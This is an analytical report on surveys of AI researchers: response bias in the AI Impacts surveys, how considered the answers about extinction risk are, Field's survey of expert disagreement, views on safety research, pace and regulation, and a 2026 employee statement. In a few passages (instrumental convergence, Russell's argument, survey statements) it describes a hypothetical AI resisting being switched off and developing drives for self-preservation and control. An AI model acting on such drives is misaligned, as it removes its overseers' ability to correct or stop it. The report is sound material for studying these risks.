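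The same argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. Of 738 people, 559 answered the question about the long-run outcome. If the 179 others were all less concerned than everyone who answered, the true median would be about a third of the way up the recorded answers, ranked from lowest to highest. A quarter of those answers were zero, so the median would be above zero but could be well below 5%. Such a sharp split between the two groups is extremely unlikely, and the 2023 survey, which hardly anyone quit, found the same median as in 2022.

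AI Impacts' count of people who quit the 2023 survey leaves out the 492 who opened it and answered nothing, 15% of everyone who opened it. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Grace considers the possible bias small because many of them had probably left before reaching that page.

In 2023, 58% of those who answered the outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, where everyone else who opened the survey would have answered below 5%, the share would fall to 48% and the median to just under 5%. So the people who saw the questions and left could have lowered the median only if nearly all of them would have answered below 5%.

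Some of the 82% who never opened the survey may have stayed away because they expected questions about extinction. Grace argues that if many had done so, many others would have quit on reaching those questions, and few did. The argument has some force, but people who had already spent ten minutes on the survey would have lost $50 by quitting, whereas those who ignored the email had not spent any time on it.

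### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

AI Impacts could not compare the opinions of respondents and non-respondents, so in 2023 it used public data to compare their backgrounds. It looked at gender, region, citations, workplace and the year they started a doctorate in random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The table shows the largest differences.

| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the average |
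|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People with a first degree from Asia | 84% |

(Grace describes the last group this way, while the paper refers to "people in Asia".)

About 10% of women replied, compared with 15% of researchers overall. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around one in ten respondents. If their share should have been 14% instead of 10%, and their average probability of extinction or disempowerment differed from men's by ten percentage points, correcting the imbalance would move the overall average by 0.4 points.

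Mitchell was right that senior people were less likely to take part, but neither seniority nor working in industry made much difference to answers about catastrophe. People who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and saw a higher risk. They were underrepresented, so the survey slightly understates researchers' concern. Correcting for this would make the forecast date for HLMI roughly a year earlier.

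Earlier surveys found similar patterns. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents in 2019 had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. The h-index measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares respondents to the 2016 survey with 399 people who did not reply. The comparison rules out a large bias from the characteristics measured, but other characteristics could still have caused one.

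None of these comparisons can show whether the researchers who replied hold the same views as those who didn't. Two professors of the same age, gender and nationality, with the same number of citations, can disagree about AI. If worried researchers reply more often than unworried ones, the sample can match the field in every characteristic that AI Impacts checked and still overstate concern.

### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

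People who work on AI safety probably reply more often than other researchers. Grace reports that many of them know the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. She estimates how many took part from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", defined in the survey as having a particular interest. Even if these respondents had all given the highest estimates of extinction risk, removing them would leave the median at 5%.

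However, about 40% of respondents had thought about the subject either "a great deal" or "a lot", and some of these may also have replied because it mattered to them. Grace therefore looks at the opposite end. Among respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to take a survey out of concern about it. (How much such answers are worth as forecasts is a separate matter.)

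This is the best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. But removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't account for skeptics who never replied. Some researchers may find talk of smarter-than-human machines silly, and so may have thought little about it and deleted the survey email. If so, among researchers with little interest in the subject, those who replied could be more concerned than those who didn't.

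Grace has a little evidence about people who refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they didn't want to, and only 12 of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. She suggests that such people might make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. If they did, the share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance in 2023 would drop from 58% to 53%, assuming that all of them would have given it a lower chance and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. If they made up two in twelve, as they did among those who used the link, the share would be almost exactly half.

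### How much bias would change the results

Another commenter on the forum tried to estimate the possible bias, and thought a threefold difference in willingness to reply was implausible given the vague invitation and the payment. Differences between groups such as academia and industry were only about 1.5-fold, and the commenter expected opinion to have no larger an effect. The table applies several ratios to the 2023 results, using the formula from the worked example.

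| Respondents who gave | Survey result | If they were 1.5 times as likely to reply | Twice as likely | Three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome at least 5% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 32% |
| Extinction or disempowerment at least 10% (general version) | 47% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
| An extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |

The median is more sensitive to who replied than the defense suggests. On the outcome question, the median would fall below 5% if researchers who gave at least 5% were only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. AI Impacts' checks cannot rule out a difference of that size among people who never opened the survey. The finding that a substantial minority sees a serious risk is much less sensitive. Even with a threefold difference in reply rates, nearly a quarter of researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at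 least a 10% chance. The bias could also run the other way, so that the survey understates concern.

To narrow this range, an organizer would have to persuade more of the missing people to answer. The forum critic proposed offering $100 to a random 4,000 researchers. If 30% accepted, that would cost $120,000, less than the $138,000 the critic calculated for the 2023 payments. One of the organizers replied that they had tried $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If a randomly chosen, better-paid group replied at a far higher rate and gave the same answers as the other respondents, large differences between respondents and non-respondents would become much less likely. If the better-paid group gave lower probabilities, the difference would provide a first estimate of the bias.

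## Whether the answers are considered beliefs

Even if every invited researcher had replied, their answers might not have been considered beliefs. Someone who had never thought about human extinction could still enter a number that did not reflect any opinion they held before reading the question.

A considered belief differs from such a guess in ways that a survey can test. The person has thought about the subject before, gives roughly the same answer when the question is reworded or put in another format, gives other answers that fit with it, and is willing to act on it. These are all matters of degree, since people who have studied a question for years still contradict themselves, and people can repeat a slogan consistently without having thought about it.

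### How much respondents had thought about the subject

In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each answer option came with an example, which Grace lists. Most of the shares below are approximate because Grace and colleagues published combined counts for the two lowest options and for the two highest.

| Answer | Example given | Share |
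|---|---|---|
| Very little | Can't remember thinking about it | About 23%, together with "a little" |
| A little | It has come up in conversation a few times | (see above) |
| A moderate amount | Reads something about it now and again | Just over a third |
| A lot | Has thought enough to have views of their own | About 30% |
| A great deal | It has been a particular interest | 10.3% |

About six in ten respondents therefore rated themselves below the level that the survey illustrated with a person who has views on the topic. Nearly all of them still gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

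Many of the answers must be first impressions, but their median (5%) is closer to the median of more considered answers (9%) than one might fear. If reflection usually led people to conclude that 5% is far too high, the more considered answers should have the lower median, unless the people who reflect are mainly those who are worried.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked experts what they knew about AI safety as well as what they believed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, plus about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in. About 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry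 and 9% worked in AI safety.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, because these help with almost any goal. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

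Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The share who had at most heard of the concept was 58% for "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) and 33% for the alignment problem (the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably).

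Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. To write them, Field transcribed 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts, used the language model Claude to extract the objections to AI safety, and turned the most common ones into statements. The table shows the mean ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
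|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
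| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The abstract gives 78% for the last statement. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

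Field sees two outlooks in these answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned. The outlooks are also associated with how soon people want AGI. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. The statement about turning AIs off got a mean rating of 3.4 from those who answered "soon" and 1.8 from those who answered "never".

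This is some evidence of considered belief, because people who typed whatever came to mind would not produce such a pattern. But Field grouped statements rather than people, and the statements are moderately correlated. The correlation between thinking AGI is too distant to worry about and thinking the risks are overstated is 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many experts must therefore hold one of these views without the other.

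Since 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both, which is odd. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an engineered virus. So the 77% is weaker support for worrying about superhuman machines than it looks.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

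Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and that people can always turn AIs off (−0.30). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

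However, the link is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and familiarity with instrumental convergence was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned (0.09). Field's chart also marks correlations of around 0.1 as statistically significant, but with 111 people a correlation must be about 0.19 or more to be significant.

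Concern could equally cause knowledge. People who fear that AI will escape control have more reason to read about it, and so to come across these terms, than people who find the idea silly. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own finding on prior thought. A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the concern. The ten or so safety researchers in Field's sample were far more worried than everyone else and probably knew the terms, so they may account for much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would show how much.

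Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Most machine learning researchers do something like this every day. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most respondents hardly knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

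Field also ran an experiment that bears on the direction of causation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, then had them rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

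Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. If so, it counts against his suggestion that ignorance explains much of the skepticism, since supplying some of the missing arguments hardly changed anyone's views. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, too few to detect a moderate shift. People may also repeat their ratings a few minutes later to appear consistent. A fairer test would give a random half of a larger group several weeks of reading and question everyone again months afterward.

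In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55% of the 671 researchers who got the question said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Both views can be right if the public misunderstands how AI works and researchers haven't read the arguments about where it might lead.

### Whether "5%" just means "small"

The answers to questions about human-level machines already fail the test of rewording, since asking about jobs instead of tasks moves the date by decades. An experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 raises a similar doubt about extinction. The institute asked college graduates from the general public for the probability in two formats. According to Bouchard, the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they had to fill in the X in "1 in X" after seeing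 examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. One example was the chance of being killed by lightning, given as 1 in 300,000. (Bouchard describes the question as being about human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues describe it as being about existential risk from AI.)

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The "1 in X" format and the examples probably both lower answers. A percentage box suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, while "1 in X" lets people add as many zeros as they like. Someone who has just read about lightning may also feel that extinction should be even less likely. Connacher Murphy of the institute replied to Bouchard that this is a problem with measuring very low probabilities and isn't typical of question wording in general. He added that the institute's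 expert panel includes its own tests of such effects.

The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys also answered 5%. If the public's answer can change from 5% to 1 in 15 million, researchers who answered 5% might have meant only that the outcome was unlikely but that they couldn't rule it out.

Grace doubts this because someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave much higher figures, and she thinks it would be strange if 5% stood for a near-zero probability while 10% or 50% was meant literally. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. She would also expect people who think about AI risk at length to come across examples of rare events and lower their estimates sharply, yet those who have thought more give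 similar or higher numbers. She concedes that many answers of 0% or 1% probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which does not affect the median.

Her point about whole numbers is weaker than it seems, because the graduates could also have entered 0 or 1, and their median was still 5%. The point is stronger when combined with the researchers' answers. In 2022 a quarter of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of exactly zero, so people who considered the risk negligible were evidently willing to say so. Grace and colleagues add that training in quantitative work may protect researchers from the effect, which is plausible but untested.

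A survey organizer could easily test this by randomly assigning researchers one of four versions of the question, using either format, with or without the examples. The 1,321 people who answered the general version of the extinction question in 2023 would have provided about 330 answers to each.

The mean depends much less on what respondents mean by small numbers, because answers of 5% or less contribute so little to it. Doubts about the answers would have to extend to those of 20% and 50% to affect the mean much.

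### The intelligence explosion questions

Comparing answers about what happens after HLMI tests whether they are consistent. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do so faster. The argument for one, as AI Impacts summarized it, is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, and within five years the feedback loop could make it more than ten times as fast. One question asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, and two others asked directly about developments within 2 and 30 years of HLMI. The table gives medians, with the number of answers in parentheses.

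| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

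The median respondent apparently gave the argument an even chance of being right, but gave dramatically faster progress soon after HLMI only a 20% chance. In 2023, however, no single person gave both answers, because each participant got only one of the three questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. In 2016, at least 105 people must have answered the first two, since those questions drew 232 and 225 answers from 352 participants. Their individual answers, unlike the medians, could show whether they contradicted themselves.

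The "even chance" is also less solid than it looks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the full spread for 2016:

| Quite likely (81–100%) | Likely (61–80%) | About even (41–60%) | Unlikely (21–40%) | Quite unlikely (0–20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 21% | 24% | 26% |

Half of the respondents considered the argument unlikely or quite unlikely. The median falls in the middle band, but a few different answers would have made it "unlikely".

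The two answers do not necessarily conflict either. The argument is about a speed-up within five years, while the other question is about one within two. The argument is also only that the loop *could* have this effect, and only if AI systems do nearly all research. HLMI is defined by what machines can do, so companies might still need years to build enough machines and hand over the work. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being correct, and a speed-up within two years a 40% chance if it is correct, should answer 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% if they think a speed-up could not happen any other way.

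The medians hardly changed in seven years, even though the predicted date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier. This is reasonable, because the questions are conditional on HLMI arriving, whenever that happens. But different people answered each time, so the stability may mean that the field has a settled view, or that people who have never considered the question tend to choose the same round numbers.

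### Whether researchers act on their answers

Willingness to act is the hardest test to apply. Forecasters often show that they mean a probability by betting on it, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Anonymous survey answers also don't commit people to anything. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made more of a commitment, but because they chose to sign, their signatures don't show how seriously a typical respondent means 5%.

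Field's results give an indirect hint about whether respondents act on their concerns. At least one in ten thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but had at most heard of the alignment problem, even though reading about it takes little effort. AI Impacts, which already lets respondents give their $50 to charity, could test action more directly by offering AI safety research as one of the choices and comparing the probabilities given by those who choose it with everyone else's. This measure would be imperfect, since someone may take the risk seriously but doubt that the money would help.

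### What rough guesses are good for

Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but still considers them worth collecting because even vague numbers can refute the claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction. She argues that the figures should be treated as rough estimates, and that the right response is often to analyze the dangers urgently and more thoroughly rather than to act on the exact values.

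The danger is that people will use the exact values anyway. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means only about 530. An official who weighed the costs of regulation against the first number would decide very differently from one who used the second, though the same public gave both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when seemingly minor changes to a question alter the answers this much, even the average answer may not be an accurate guide.

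Grace and Thomas Dietterich both want more analysis of the risks, though Dietterich refused to take the 2023 survey. Nobody has shown whether a headline figure of 5% makes people more likely to do that analysis or lets them feel that experts have already done it.

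## What researchers want done about safety, pace and regulation

Two researchers who both give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance may want opposite things done about it. One may want a slowdown, while the other thinks that delaying benefits such as new medicines would do more harm. Questions about what researchers want are easier to answer than forecasting questions, since someone can be badly wrong about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and still know whether they want more safety research. But the answers depend on wording, because people who agree on a phrase such as "slower progress" can have very different policies in mind.

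### The alignment problem in Russell's words

AI Impacts introduced the alignment problem by summarizing an argument Stuart Russell published in 2014. Russell wrote that the main danger from highly advanced AI is its skill at making decisions, not the possibility that it becomes conscious. He argued that the goals people give a machine may not match their values, which are very hard to write down. He also argued that a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

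Russell explained mathematically why a small omission from a system's goal can matter so much. If the system controls n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, so that, in his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a city has a computer set its traffic lights on a 90-second cycle to minimize the average delay for cars. Every second of green for pedestrians makes the cars wait longer, and the goal doesn't include pedestrians, so the best solution gives them no time at all. A better program is more likely to find that solution, whereas a clumsy one might leave pedestrians a few seconds by accident.

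After this summary, respondents said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how hard the problem was, and how valuable working on it was today. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very important problem, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |

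Answers about the value of working on the problem were much less favorable. In 2016, only 8% of respondents thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 63% thought it less valuable. By 2022, 27% thought it more valuable and 40% less valuable. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 again did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

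A researcher can think a problem is very important and still not want to work on it now. Some may doubt that anyone can usefully study how to control machines that don't exist yet. Others may think that enough people are already working on the problem, or that the hardest problems yield too little to be worth the time. The first reason has weakened since 2016 because researchers can now test control methods on capable systems, which may be why fewer respondents in 2022 rated the work as less valuable.

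There are two reasons for some caution about the importance ratings. Respondents had just read a case for taking the problem seriously, written by one of its best-known advocates, and no reply to it. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving a random half of respondents a one-sentence description instead. Russell's problem is also broader than the danger of extinction. A respondent may call it very important because of programs like the one in the traffic example, or because video sites that maximize viewing time recommend things people later regret watching. The 54% in 2023 therefore doesn't measure the share of researchers who think misaligned AI could destroy humanity.

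### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it does now.

| Survey | Answers | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

(AI Impacts gave 69% for 2022 in its first report on that survey.)

Given the sample sizes, the 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point rise after that easily could be. The 19-point rise came entirely from the share who answered "much more", which went from 14% to 33%, while the share who answered "more" was 35% in both years.

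Neither ChatGPT nor the public debate of 2023 can have caused the increase in support for safety research between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, because the 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Earlier predicted dates for HLMI can't explain it either. Support rose sharply between those two surveys, although the predicted date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year. When that date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, support hardly changed.

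Respondents were given a broad definition of AI safety research. It covered any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. It excluded reductions in risk that come from making systems more capable, such as when a translation program makes fewer dangerous errors because it translates better.

Four examples followed the definition: making machine learning systems safer by making them easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, proving mathematically that AI systems meet their specifications, and studying policies that would maximize the public benefits of AI. A researcher who wants more of only one of these could answer "more". The 70% may therefore include people who care about interpretability or good policy but think research on extinction is a waste of money.

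In 2023 AI Impacts gave a random half of the respondents a fifth example, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found that it did not affect the answers. Respondents may have already taken the definition to include bias, or they may have paid little attention to the examples. A more informative experiment would give each group only one example. If support stayed near 70% when the only example was research on existential risk, that would be much stronger evidence that respondents support such research.

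The question also measures support relative to the amount of safety research respondents believe exists, so they answer "more" whenever their ideal amount is higher than that. Safety research grew considerably between 2016 and 2023. If ideals had stayed the same and respondents had noticed the growth, fewer of them should have asked for more. Instead, the share asking for more rose, which suggests that their ideal level increased faster than the level they thought existed. But a respondent who didn't follow the subject could have answered "more" in 2023 without knowing how much had changed.

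This also helps explain why most respondents want more safety research even though they don't consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on than others. The definition covers far more than Russell's problem, and someone can think a neglected subject deserves extra money without thinking it deserves more than any other. The question also didn't include a cost, and respondents might have answered differently if the money had to come from their own grants.

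### Faster or slower progress

More safety research is relatively easy to support because it doesn't require anyone to stop building more capable systems. In 2023 AI Impacts asked the more contentious question of which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
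|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% |

Respondents were far more divided about pace than about safety research, which 70% wanted more of. Slightly more preferred faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), and four in five chose the current speed or one step either side of it. Since 66% chose the current speed or faster, many respondents must have wanted both more safety research and progress at least as fast as it was.

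AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the common objection that a cautious company or country would fall behind less cautious ones. The 35% would therefore welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone, but presumably fewer of them would want their own employer or country to slow down alone. The question also didn't specify what would cause the change in speed, so a respondent could prefer slower progress but oppose any law to bring it about.

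Researchers who see a risk of catastrophe have a reason to want slower progress only if they expect people to use the extra time to reduce that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks a five-year delay would lower it only to 9.9% may prefer to have the benefits sooner. Someone who puts it at 3% but thinks a delay would cut it to 1% has a much better reason to slow down. No published survey question measures how much researchers think a delay would help, although their disagreement about pace may largely depend on it.

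In the London survey of 2024, about four in ten researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, although it may look like more support for slowing down. Someone who is content with the current speed, or would even like it to be somewhat higher, can still reject "as quickly as possible", since that phrase suggests dropping every precaution that takes time. The four in ten therefore include an unknown number of people who don't want AI progress to slow down.

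The share who want the greatest speed is easier to compare. In the AI Impacts survey, 16% chose "much faster". In Severin Field's survey, 23% wanted AGI as fast as possible, and in the London survey 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The samples and wording differ, and the London figure may be higher because agreeing with a ready-made statement takes less conviction than choosing the extreme of a scale. Still, fewer than a third of respondents in each survey wanted maximum speed.

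O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, the scholarly society for AI research, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% did the reverse. The first option is hard to reject, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance. The choice also mattered less to people who did not expect current methods to lead to AGI, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

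### The survey reported in November 2026

Opinion on pace may have shifted considerably since then. On November 7, 2026, Sandle reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. Sandle interprets this as a sign that unease about the pace has spread well beyond safety campaigners.

The difference between this result and the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 doesn't show how many researchers changed their minds, because the 2023 question was about AI progress as a whole and had no option for stopping. A researcher may want companies to stop building ever larger general-purpose models and still hope for faster progress in medical imaging. That person might have answered "somewhat faster" in 2023 and would now count among those who want frontier development to slow down or stop.

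AI progress has also sped up since 2023, so a researcher who was happy with that year's speed might now ask for a slowdown to return to it. The majority could therefore have grown without anyone's preferred speed changing. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking about a specific rate, such as one major new model per company per year, instead of the current speed.

Readers also can't weigh this result like the earlier ones without knowing the survey's sampling frame, response rate and exact wording. A majority for slowing down would be a striking change from 2023 if the organizers contacted recent conference authors and 15% replied, but unsurprising if they contacted people who had already signed statements about AI risk.

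### Regulation and trust

The fullest early evidence on who researchers think should set limits on AI comes from the 2019 survey of conference authors described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The same survey included questions about human-level machine intelligence under a changed definition. Researchers' views of the military and of technology companies already had practical consequences by then. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against their company's part in Project Maven, a U.S. Department of Defense computer vision project.

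Respondents rated how far they trusted various organizations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest.

| Level of trust | Organizations |
|---|---|
| High | International organizations, scientific organizations |
| Moderate | Most Western technology companies |
| Low | National militaries, Chinese technology companies, Facebook |

Zhang and her colleagues compared these ratings with a 2018 survey of the American public. Researchers and the public differed most on the U.S. military, which the public trusted more than most other institutions. Nationality probably explains part of the difference, because the researchers came from many countries and non-Americans have less reason to trust the U.S. military.

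Respondents had little trust in militaries but did not reject all military work. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. A majority wanted the field's own institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. A strong majority thought AI safety research should have higher priority, which suggests that much of the increase in support since 2016 had happened by 2019.

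These ratings are now mostly of historical interest. In 2019 no company sold a general-purpose AI system to hundreds of millions of people, and governments had hardly begun to regulate AI. Researchers who trust a company to publish research responsibly may not trust it to decide alone whether to release a model that can break into computer systems.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center published the views of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that these experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

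| Answer | Experts | U.S. adults |
|---|---|---|
| More worried that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Since 56% and 53% add up to more than 100%, at least some experts must want more regulation from a government they don't trust. These views can be consistent, because a person can think that officials regulate badly and that companies left to themselves would behave worse. Distrust may also explain the worry about weak regulation, if experts expect officials to understand too little or to give in to lobbying.

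Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be inclined to think well of an employer they chose. The overall figure of 55% depends partly on how many experts came from each group.

The London survey found a similar divide over training data. Tech Brew reports that 25% of researchers in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers were closer to the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from whoever created the material. One would expect this gap from self-interest, since companies need the data and academics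 write some of it.

Researchers agree most on the vaguest proposals. O'Donovan and colleagues found that almost all respondents considered it important for regulators to look at how AI affects different groups of people, and women felt this more strongly than men. Few people would say regulators should ignore such differences, and the question doesn't cover what regulators should do about them. The 4% of researchers who named regulation as their main worry about AI wanted different things. The team's category includes concerns about too little regulation, too much and the wrong kind, and its sample answer is a complaint about "poorly thought out policy making" driven by hype.

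Pew and the London team each asked a general question about regulation, so their results don't show support for a particular law. Someone who worries about weak regulation may want labels on AI-generated images, liability for accidents or a limit on the computing power used for training. Specialists in AI safety and governance have rated many such practices individually, but surveys of the wider field have mostly covered regulation in general.

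### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns about automated AI research and asks the U.S. government to support international work on technical and political ways to control how fast that research advances. The signers' reason is that society may need more time, but competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down.

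Fortune (2026), in its report on the statement, explains that such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control. The signatories are in effect asking for a way to create the situation that AI Impacts told its respondents to assume in 2023, in which a change of speed affected all projects equally.

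The list of signatures can't show how common the statement's view is among employees, even though it has more names than the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys had respondents combined. People who disagreed with the request had no way to say so, so the list could look the same even if every employee had been asked and nine in ten had rejected it. Employees who didn't sign may have opposed the request, worried about their jobs, disliked one sentence or never seen the statement.

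The share of employees who signed is also unknown, since it depends on who counts. If the companies had 10,000 relevant employees, 1,171 signatures would be about 12% of them, but with 50,000 they would be about 2%. Several signatories work for Google, where most employees aren't involved in building AI models. The list was open to employees in general, not just researchers, and includes executives such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The number of names also depends on how long the list stays open and how widely people circulate it, so its 5% growth in a month, to 1,224 names by August according to the newsletter The Attack Surface, doesn't necessarily reflect a change in opinion.

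AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, whereas the signatories signed the statement publicly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some of their employees may have found it easier to sign because their leaders had, and some may have felt that they should. Others may have held back because they didn't want to take a public position on their employer's business.

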